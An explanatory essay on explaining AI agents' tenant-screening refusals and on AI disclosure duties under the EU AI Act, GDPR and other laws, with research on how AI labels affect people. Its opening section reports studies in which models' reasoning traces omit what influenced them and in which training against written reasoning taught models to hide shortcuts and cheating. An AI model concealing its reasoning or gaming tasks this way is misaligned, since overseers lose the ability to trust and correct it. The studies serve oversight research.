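Many agents write text, called a reasoning trace, while working towards an action. The model generates this trace in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that influenced the decision. A reader could still take it for a statement of reasons, because the agent writes it before the decision and it often reads like a person thinking a problem through.

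Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

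Those models are now well out of date, and the hints were simple. The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that took some work to decode. The models nearly always showed in the trace that they had used the hint, because they couldn't use it without writing out the steps. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well an observer could predict a model's behaviour from its trace. Longer reasoning generally made prediction easier, and the reinforcement learning they examined did not make it much harder.

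These results suggest that a trace is most reliable when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. A model may need to do this to calculate a tenant's average income from six months of irregular payments. It doesn't need to write anything to decide that two people with the same name are the same person, or to count gambling against a tenant, so the trace may leave out the influences that a tenant would most want to know about.

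Training can also make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

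A provider of tenant screening software could easily repeat the mistake by training its agent to avoid traces that mention an applicant's religion. The agent might stop mentioning religion while still taking it into account. The traces would then look better to a lawyer even though they had become less reliable evidence of how the agent decides. A provider should therefore train and test the agent on its decisions rather than on its traces.

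Even an accurate trace would make a poor statement of reasons under EU law. It may run to thousands of words and include dead ends and other people's data, and the CJEU has held that a detailed description of every step is not a proper explanation. In practice, several AI laboratories give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the letting agency might be giving the tenant one model's summary of another model's account.

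Asking the agent afterwards why it refused the tenant is usually worse. Given the policy and the outcome, the model can easily produce a justification that fits both, even if that justification played no part in the decision.

### Why keep the traces?

A trace can still be good evidence of what the agent considered. If it contains the sentence "Dates of birth differ, but the name is unusual, so probably the same person," a reviewer knows that the agent had both dates and discounted the difference. Without the trace, the reviewer could not tell whether the agent had overlooked the dates or never received them, which are problems the agency would need to fix in different ways.

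A trace that doesn't mention a factor is much weaker evidence than one that does. The gambling payments may have influenced the decision even if the trace omits them, as the hints did in Anthropic's experiment. An agency should therefore not use such a trace to prove that an improper factor played no part. A tenant could reasonably rely on a trace that does mention one, because a model is unlikely to report a false influence that makes its decision look worse.

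A reviewer should also compare the trace with the log. If the trace includes a check of the date of birth but the log contains no retrieval of it, the trace is wrong. Keeping traces means storing more personal data, so once the time for appeals has passed, the agency might delete them before it deletes the log.

### Explaining by what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different outcome, such as "without the debt, the application would have passed". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), largely because a company can give such an explanation without revealing how its model works. The CJEU seems to have had this kind of explanation in mind when it suggested telling CK how far different data would have changed her result.

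In its simplest form, the method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is the tenant's file, f(x) the decision and d a measure of how much two files differ, the explanation is the altered file x′ that solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

A refusal may have several true counterfactual explanations. Under rule A, the tenant would have passed without the debt, but would also have passed with the debt and a score of 650. If the agency gave only the second explanation, the tenant would spend a year improving their score and never hear about the debt. It is better to give a counterfactual for each fact that was essential to the refusal, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one for somebody trying to find an error.

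Counterfactuals also don't show whether a fact is correct. "Without the debt of £2,300 you would have passed" helps the tenant because they know they don't owe £2,300. If the error were in something they couldn't recognise, such as a risk category, a counterfactual would help them very little.

### Rerunning the agent

A company can calculate whether a counterfactual is true if the decision came from a fixed formula, but if it came from an agent, the company has to run the agent again on an altered file. The test needs the same model version, instructions and policy, and stored copies of whatever the tools returned the first time. A live search might return different data, and nobody could then tell whether the new data or the altered file had changed the result.

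One rerun is not enough, because agents give varying outputs. Models often pick their words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, the way servers group requests can alter the output. A small difference early on can lead an agent to make a different tool call and end up somewhere else. The agency should therefore run each version of the file many times and compare the refusal rates. These results are invented:

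| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Debt removed | 1 |
| Debt kept, score raised from 590 to 650 | 2 |

Removing the debt cuts the refusal rate from 95% to 5%, which strongly supports the debt as a reason. If the agent had still refused 12 times out of 20 without the debt, something else would have been contributing to the refusals, and the agency could have removed the gambling payments as well to see whether the rate fell further. This test essentially applies Anthropic's experiment to a real decision, and it can reveal influences that the trace leaves out. But removing the gambling payments first would probably change nothing, because the debt is enough for a refusal by itself.

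Twenty runs give only a rough answer. If the agent never refused the corrected file in 20 runs, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also measures only how the agent tends to behave, so a reviewer needs the log to prove what happened in the original run.

The decision is harder to explain if the agent refuses the original file in only 11 runs out of 20. The tenant's refusal was then close to a coin toss, and nothing in the file explains why this run ended in refusal. An honest explanation would have to include the fact that the agent treats identical applications differently, which is itself a good ground for challenging the decision.

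The AI laboratory may have retired the model by the time the tenant complains, so the agency would do better to run the test before sending the refusal. With 2,000 applications a year, this should be affordable. The agency could also avoid much of the problem by using the agent only to collect facts and having ordinary software apply rules A and B. The software would give the same answer every time and could report which conditions the tenant had failed. The agent could still match the wrong person to a debt, but the agency would know to check the match.

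### A poor statement and a good one

Many rejection emails look something like this:

> Thank you for your interest in Flat 12. After careful consideration, we are unable to proceed with your application. Our decision was based on a range of factors, including your credit profile and our affordability criteria.

The tenant can't challenge any of it because the email doesn't say which factors mattered or where the information came from. "Careful consideration" also suggests that a person read the application, but nobody did. A lender that sent this would probably breach Regulation B.

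A better statement uses the facts in the log:

> We refused your application for Flat 12. An AI agent made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The agent found that you had a credit score of 590 and an unpaid debt of £2,300 (register reference 88-213). We refuse applicants who have both a score below 650 and an unpaid debt of more than £500, so you would have passed without the debt or with a score of 650 or more. The agent linked the debt to you because the debtor has your name, but it did not confirm that the debtor has your date of birth. If the debt is not yours, you can reply to this email and a member of staff will compare the register entry with your application.

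This version is about 130 words long and discloses no source code, model weights or scoring formula. It reveals that somebody with the tenant's name owes £2,300, and the agency can justify that disclosure more easily if the register is public. The agency should include the sentence beginning "Without the debt" only if it has tested the claim or if ordinary software applies the rule.

The paragraph about the match is the most valuable, and the agency might never have to send it. If the agency's software had to fill in the basis for the match from the log before any refusal went out, it would find that the dates of birth differ, which breaks rule B. It could then stop the email.

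## When people must be told that a machine is involved

The better of the two refusal emails says that an AI agent made the decision, but not that an AI agent wrote the email. EU law treats these as separate facts. The software company must make sure the tenant knows that an AI agent is writing to them, and the letting agency must tell the tenant how it decides.

### Four duties

An interaction disclosure tells a person that they are dealing with an AI system. A decision notice tells a person that an organisation is using, or has used, an automated system to make a decision about them. Content marking adds a machine-readable sign, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that AI generated the content. A content label indicates the same thing in a form that people can see or hear.

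| Duty | Who owes it in the EU | Rule | Does the refused tenant get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction disclosure | Provider | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Very probably |
| Content marking | Provider | AI Act, Article 50(2) | In principle, but the email may be too short |
| Content label | Deployer | AI Act, Article 50(4) | No |
| Decision notice | Organisation that decides | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14; AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes under the GDPR, uncertain under the AI Act |

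One of these duties can apply without the others. A scoring model that has no contact with people may require a decision notice but not an interaction disclosure. A chatbot that tells callers when a letting agency opens may need the disclosure but not the notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, give the most detailed reading of Article 50. They are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the article means, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

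### Does the agent interact with the tenant?

According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) covers AI systems that their providers intend to interact directly with natural persons. A traditional out-of-office reply isn't covered because it isn't AI. A spam filter isn't covered because nobody can hold an exchange with it, so it doesn't interact. The article also excludes a tool that helps a customer service employee write replies, since it has no direct contact with the customer, and two back-end systems that swap data nobody reads, since they have no contact with a natural person.

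The letting agency's agent is an AI system that emails people directly, so the only doubt is whether it interacts with them. The guidelines require that a two-way exchange be possible, though it can be as short as one prompt and one reply. If the tenant can answer the email and the agent responds, the condition is met. If the refusal comes from a no-reply address, the software company could argue that the tenant merely submitted a form and received a result, and the guidelines do exclude back-end systems whose output a person sees but can't respond to. But the agent did respond to the tenant's application, and the guidelines' examples of disclosure include an agent's email with an AI label at the top, so a cautious provider would add the label.

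### Agents that contact other people

The person using an AI agent knows it is a machine, but the people it contacts may not. The European Commission therefore applies Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act to agents that can deal with third parties while making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating contracts. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

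Naming the person or company behind the agent is useful because a tenant who knows only that "an AI" refused them doesn't know where to complain. However, Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A provider whose agent hid whom it was acting for could argue in court that the Commission had added a duty the legislature never enacted.

Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact. A software company might sell the same agent to a letting agency that connects it to email and to a bank that uses it only on internal files. When providers can't tell in advance, under the guidelines they should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including an employee who is answering for a company. Since language models don't follow every instruction,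 the most dependable solution is probably for ordinary software to add a fixed disclosure line to every outgoing message.

Agents should also disclose that they are AI to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, and when they rely on another AI system's output. On a generous reading, the screening agent would have to tell the letting agency's staff if another firm's AI agent had matched the debt to the tenant. Staff might then check the match, but the tenant would not be told.

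Interaction disclosure protects only the people the agent deals with. If a shop's agent emails a police officer to report a theft, the officer must be told that an agent wrote the report. A customer wrongly accused in the report has had no contact with the agent, so Article 50(1) doesn't require that the customer be told. The article exempts systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, but a shop's agent would rarely have that authority. The exemption doesn't cover a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public.

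### What counts as disclosure

Providers may choose how to inform people, as long as the information is clear, distinguishable and available by the first interaction. The European Commission rejects several common methods when used alone, including a clause in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, a general statement that a website's services use AI, and ambiguous words such as "assistant". An email signed "Lettings Assistant" would therefore fail. "An AI agent wrote this email for Example Lettings" would identify both the machine and the company.

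One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier contexts, including financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. An agent that discusses the refusal with the tenant over several days should therefore probably identify itself more than once. Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI when somebody asks or seems confused.

No disclosure is necessary if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average member of the audience the provider can foresee must have "almost no doubt left", and general awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does an internal tool for trained staff, but a helpdesk chatbot does not.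 The software company can't safely rely on the exception for an agent that emails tenants, because they include elderly people and people with little experience of AI.

The Commission points out that it is becoming harder to tell an AI system from a human. The exception should therefore narrow as models improve, even as people get used to agents.

### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. For agents, the European Commission limits this requirement to output that people are meant to perceive. Reasoning traces, web requests, source code and messages that only machines read need no mark. The provider must therefore mark the agent's email to the tenant, but not its internal result "same person".

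Standard editing is also exempt. If an employee writes the refusal and an AI system corrects the grammar, the provider needn't mark the result, but it must do so if the system's rewrite changes the text's style and meaning. The guidelines exempt translations but treat summaries as new content.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical details. Under the Code, providers apply at least two layers of marking to audio, images, video and "containerised" text (text in a file that can carry metadata). One layer is signed, time-stamped metadata recording that AI generated or altered the content. This metadata is easy to check but easy to lose when somebody copies the content into another file. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark within the content itself. The Code requires both because no single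 technique is yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough.

A watermark is sufficient for free-form text, such as the body of an email, because such text can't carry metadata. The watermark is mandatory only for text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), because shorter passages contain too few word choices to hold one reliably.

Both refusal emails fall below that threshold, so neither needs a watermark under the Code. If the letting agency's agent sent the same text as a PDF, the provider would have to add signed metadata to the file.

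Even if the email is marked, the tenant might have no way to check it. Providers must make detection tools available, generally free of charge, but the Code lets them restrict the tools for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead.

### Labels that people can see or hear

Deployers must label deepfakes. The AI Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An email is text, so it can't be a deepfake. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include people who could plausibly exist. If the letting agency sent its refusal as a video of a realistic but invented employee, it would probably have to label the video. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional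 need only a less intrusive disclosure.

The other labelling duty covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. "Published" means that an indeterminate and fairly large number of people can read it, so private correspondence such as the refusal doesn't count. An AI-generated article on the agency's website about new rent controls probably would count.

The agency could publish that article without a label if it had undergone human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation held editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines require a review of the substance, including fact-checking. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval is not enough, and the exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the human has signed off. The publisher should also make the identity and contact details of the responsible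 person or organisation easy to find.

These conditions resemble the tests for meaningful human involvement in a decision, and they raise the same problem of proof. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code requires publishers to document how they organise their reviews but not to record each review. A regulator who suspects that an editor approved an article unread may therefore find a written procedure but no evidence that anyone followed it. The lack of individual records is reasonable for a newsroom that publishes hundreds of items a day, but each decision to refuse a tenant needs its own record.

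The Code offers three EU icons for labels: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that leads to further information. Freshfields reports that people in user tests noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". Deployers may use their own design if it meets the Code's specifications, but people must be able to recognise it without clicking on anything. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer.

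### What signing the Code settles

The Code appeared on 10 June 2026. Its first section covers marking by providers, and its second covers labelling by deployers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories of the first section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

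Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must demonstrate compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, they may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and may receive more requests for information. Signatories aren't guaranteed to be compliant, since the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

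More importantly for agents, the Code doesn't cover interaction disclosure. The European Commission says the Code supports compliance with Article 50(2), (4) and (5). Paragraph 5 governs how and when people receive the information, but the Code applies it only to marks and labels. The software company could sign the Code, watermark every long email correctly and still break Article 50(1), because a tenant can't see a watermark. A letting agency choosing a supplier should therefore ask to see the agent's first message, even if the supplier has signed.

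### What changed in August and December

Interaction disclosure and content labels have been mandatory since 2 August 2026, both for new systems and for those already on the market. The marking duty began on the same date, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The Commission's pages are not entirely consistent about this extension. Its question-and-answer page, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the extension as if it also covered the labelling duty. The guidelines limit it to Article 50(2), and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) likewise mentions only marking and detection. A company that relied on the question-and-answer page and left a deepfake unlabelled in October would have had a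 weak defence.

Content from before 2 August needs no retroactive mark or label, except that a deployer who generated a public-interest text in July and published it in September had to label it. Signatories of the Code must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields. Until then, somebody with a suspicious document may have to try each provider's detector in turn.

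Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 50. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized ones. The tenant can complain to the market surveillance authority that the agent never identified itself, but a successful complaint would not reopen the refusal.

### Notices about the decision

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because the duty covers systems that only assist, a deployer can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision. A recital adds that the notice should give the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. The European Commission allows companies to combine this notice with an interaction disclosure in a single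 message.

This duty begins on 2 December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. It may never apply to the letting agency's agent, which could fall outside Annex III or be exempt as an older system. The guidelines confirm that the exemption for older systems doesn't extend to Article 50. In 2028, the AI Act could therefore entitle a tenant to know that an AI agent wrote the email but not that the agent refused the application.

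The GDPR fills much of this gap, because Articles 13 and 14 already require notice of solely automated decisions. But if an employee genuinely considered a tenant's application with advice from an AI agent, the tenant might receive no notice under either law.

California's privacy regulations require a "pre-use notice" from 1 January 2027. A business must give the notice by the time it collects the personal data it plans to process, or before processing data it already holds. The notice must state the specific purpose, and a phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is too general. It must also explain how the system uses personal data to reach a decision, how to request information about the decision, and how to opt out, or how to appeal if the business offers a human appeal instead.

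Colorado's most useful notice is the explanation described above, which comes only after an adverse outcome.

Australian Privacy Principle 1.7, which applies from 10 December 2026, requires an organisation to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its computer programs use and what kinds of decisions they make. The policy must also list the kinds of decisions for which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Matching a debt to a tenant would probably count. The principle does not require the organisation to notify people individually.

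| Rule | When the person can find out | Does it apply if a human genuinely decides? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Usually before the decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | The article sets no time | Yes, if the system assists |
| California | Before the system uses their data | No |
| Colorado | Within 30 days after an adverse outcome | Probably, if the output affected the result |
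| Australia | Whenever they read the privacy policy | Yes, if the program's part is substantial and direct |

A notice before the decision lets the tenant object, send extra documents or apply elsewhere. It can't mention the debt, because the agent hasn't yet matched it to anyone. A notice after the decision can mention the debt, but by then the flat may have gone to someone else. Both notices help the tenant, while a privacy policy mainly helps researchers, journalists and regulators who compare policies across companies.

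AI agents make advance notices harder to write, because an agent with access to several databases may consult one the notice doesn't list. A letting agency should restrict its agent to the listed sources, or it will unknowingly send some tenants an inaccurate notice.

### China, South Korea and the American states

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They also give platforms a larger role than Article 50 does. A Chinese platform must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output, whereas the EU's guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels. A Chinese provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider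 must then keep a log for at least six months.

These measures concern content, so they wouldn't require a company to tell a tenant how it reached a decision. China's Personal Information Protection Law separately gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses to notify users in advance if a product or service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI includes systems used for loan screening and hiring. Businesses must also label generative output. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. Businesses owe the notice to users, whom the Act distinguishes from the people an AI system affects. When a letting agency uses an AI agent to screen tenants, the agency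 is arguably the user, so the tenant might not be entitled to the notice.

American state laws on chatbots mostly cover conversations, not decisions. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, generally requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI only if the consumer clearly asks, so a tenant would have to suspect that an agent was involved before they could use the law to find out. Regulated professions must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions. Maine's 2025 law requires disclosure if a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies a similar test to companion chatbots but excludes bots used only for customer service.

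### Three hard cases

Suppose Maria gives a personal agent access to her mailbox, and it emails a landlord about a flat from her address and signs with her name. The landlord would reasonably think that Maria wrote the email, so the exception for obvious cases can't apply. Under the European Commission's reading, the message should disclose that an AI agent is writing on Maria's behalf. This duty falls on the agent's provider. Maria has no duty under Article 50 because she is using the agent for a purely personal purpose. It is less clear who is responsible if she tells the agent to leave the disclosure out. Under the guidelines, providers are responsible for the system as they put it on the market, so a provider might escape blame if she circumvented a safeguard. A provider that offered a setting to turn disclosure off would struggle to claim that it had designed the agent to inform people.

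In the second case, the letting agency's agent drafts the refusal and an employee sends it. If the employee has properly reviewed the draft and is the person the tenant is really corresponding with, the tenant isn't interacting directly with an AI system, and the agency owes no interaction disclosure. But the guidelines warn companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid this duty. If the employee sends drafts without opening them, the tenant should still get the disclosure. The marking duty applies to the generated text whoever sends it. Reviewing the email's wording also doesn't make the refusal a human decision, so if the employee edits the text but never looks at the debt, the agency still owes the tenant a decision notice under the GDPR.

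In the third case, Maria's agent negotiates the rent with the letting agency's agent. If nobody reads the messages, they are communication between machines and need neither disclosure nor marks. But Maria may be following the exchange on her phone, and the agency's agent cannot reliably detect this. Under the guidelines, disclosure depends on whether contact with a person is reasonably likely, and people tend to read messages about their own rent. The agency's agent should therefore identify itself and the agency in its first message. The exemption from marking also applies only while no person perceives the messages, so the provider's duty could depend on whether Maria reads them. It would be simpler to mark every message long enough to carry a watermark.

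Maria may still miss the disclosure if her own agent summarises the negotiation and leaves that line out. The agency's provider can't prevent this, but her agent's provider is better placed to, since under the guidelines an agent should be open with the person instructing it when it relies on another AI system's output. If her agent writes "the agency will accept £1,150", it should add that the offer came from the agency's AI agent, so that Maria knows to ask a person to confirm it before she gives notice on her current flat.

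## What disclosure does to the people who see it

The rules on disclosure assume that people are better off once they know a machine is involved. For labels, that assumption rests on four premises:

1. People notice the label.
2. They understand what it means.
3. It moves their judgment in the right direction.
4. They can act on the new judgment.

A label protects someone only if all four premises hold for that person. If the first premise held for 80% of people, and each later one held for 80% of those who remained, the label would protect about 41% of people.

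### Noticing and understanding

People notice a prominent label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. About a third saw an EU-style "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards. However, 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one, so some of that recall was probably guesswork. People would presumably be less likely to notice a line at the foot of an email than a permanent banner.

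The EU's icons were tested with users in several member states. According to an annex to the Code of Practice, every design scored highly for being noticed, even without an added word such as "modified". The annex includes no sample size or scores, but states that the full study will be published.

Many people seem to misread disclosure labels as warnings. A label tells people where content came from, and under the Code it isn't meant to show whether the content is trustworthy. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a series of posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Some participants saw the label "AI-generated" on certain AI images, while others saw "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief by about 9 points on a 100-point scale (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations), although they mean different things.

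People can also misjudge how much the AI did. Altay and Gilardi found that readers distrusted headlines labelled AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because readers assumed AI had written everything. AlgoSoc therefore recommends labels that show the degree of AI involvement.

### Does judgment improve?

If people treat an AI label as a sign of falsehood, it will help them recognize false content but also lead them to doubt true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, each pairing a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

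| Post | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More correct |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer correct |
| True claim, real photograph | No detectable change |

Labels raised the chance of correctly rejecting a false claim with an AI image only slightly, from 82.1% to 84.9% (first row). The third row is more worrying, because people who had got used to labels took a missing label as reassurance, and a real photograph can easily accompany a false claim.

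To combine the four rows, the researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Each person's score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims they accept, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no general tendency to believe or disbelieve, that is a fall from about 59% correct answers to 58%. The labels didn't improve judgment overall, as their supporters expect them to, but the fall only just reached statistical significance and doesn't show that labels do serious harm.

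Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that labelling some pictures made people believe the unlabelled ones more, by about 2 points out of 100. The increase was clear only for authentic photographs, where greater belief is correct. For unlabelled AI images, it was about 1 point and not statistically significant. If that estimate is right and doesn't vary with the number of labels, labelling would do more good than harm for AI images as long as no more than about eight went unlabelled for each one labelled.

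### Labels and persuasion

Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6% of participants believed what they were told about the author.

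Some earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Both results can be right, because people can rate an argument as weak and still be persuaded by it.

It is also not obvious that a label should reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and it is sensible to give a sound argument the same weight whoever wrote it. A better test uses an AI system that gives bad advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on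 any measured outcome. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained just as convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had more success disclosing a chatbot's purpose. They instructed their chatbot to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was doing so. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label, a difference that was practically zero in their statistical model. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and a quotation of the chatbot's instructions.

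These two 2026 experiments may have had different results because one disclosure was more specific. Ibrahim and colleagues warned people about what the chatbot might do, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told them what the chatbot had been instructed to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that an interface exposing an AI agent's manipulative tactics reduced people's intention to rely on the agent's advice by 0.52 standard deviations. The subject matter may also explain the difference, since people may give up an opinion about policy more easily than the belief that they behaved well in a quarrel.

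The plain AI label also gave participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment little new information, because 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. Maria may know that too when she negotiates her rent with the letting agency's AI agent. It would probably help her more to be told that the agent has instructions to get the highest rent it can. The AI Act doesn't require this, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, so somebody would have to be able to audit it. The agent's stored instructions would be the obvious thing to check.

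### Acting on a label

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that people looked up a news article's sources more often after a one-line notice that AI had helped write it, and more often still after a detailed notice. Only the detailed notice reduced trust and subscriptions. This is encouraging, but the study had 40 participants and could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the short notice.

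Sharing seems harder to influence. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that labels disclosing only AI origin had little effect on people's intention to engage with misleading posts, while labels that warned of harm were better at discouraging sharing.

The refused tenant can do even less with the disclosure. If the email is labeled only as written by an AI agent, the tenant has no source to look up and no decision to make differently.

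### Who pays for honesty

Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu's *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports the classic field experiment on how disclosure affects sales. A financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, some through a chatbot and some through human staff. The chatbot sold as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

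Luo's result is hard to reconcile with the newer experiments, in which an AI label changed almost nothing. One reason for the difference is that Luo's customers could hang up, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete two rounds of conversation, so the newer design can't measure how many people would have refused to talk. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2019, and customers now expect to meet them, so the 2019 figure is a poor estimate of what disclosure would cost a company today.

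Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. This held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. A chatbot vendor's summary, Datbot's *AI transparency with customers*, reports that trust fell by 18% for an advertiser and 20% for graphic designers. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and it fell less, but still fell, among people with favourable attitudes to technology. It fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the users disclosed it themselves.

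This gives companies a reason to gamble. Let s be the cost of disclosing, L the larger cost of being exposed, and q the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about these costs will stay silent whenever:

q × L < s

If being caught hiding its use of AI harms a company twice as much as disclosing it, the company is better off staying silent as long as the chance of being caught is below 50%. For an automated email, the chance is probably far lower, since the recipient sees only the text. A company that discloses then loses business to a competitor that uses the same software and doesn't mention it.

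A legal duty to disclose adds fines to L and inspections to q. Schilke and Reimann found the same trust penalty when disclosure was mandatory, so the duty doesn't restore the lost trust. It does extend that loss to every company that uses AI. Companies that employ people instead of AI keep an advantage, which seems fair if their customers prefer people. Weak enforcement could be worse for honest companies than no rule, because once most AI content carries a label, customers may take a missing label as a sign that a human did the work.

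Decision notices create a different incentive. The letting agency loses little if a tenant it has already refused trusts it less, but every appeal takes up staff time. The agency therefore has a reason to write a notice that satisfies the law without prompting an appeal.

### Disclosure as respect

One could object that these experiments miss the point, because people are owed the truth about who is dealing with them whether or not it changes what they do. A statement released with the Code of Practice, and reposted in CEPIC's *Commission publishes code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, says that Europeans "have a right to know" and that "Transparency is how we protect trust". The experiments count against the claim about trust but have no bearing on the right to know. Kovalchuk (2026) makes a political case for that right in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules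 Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, arguing that voters can't give informed consent to power if they can't tell what they are looking at.

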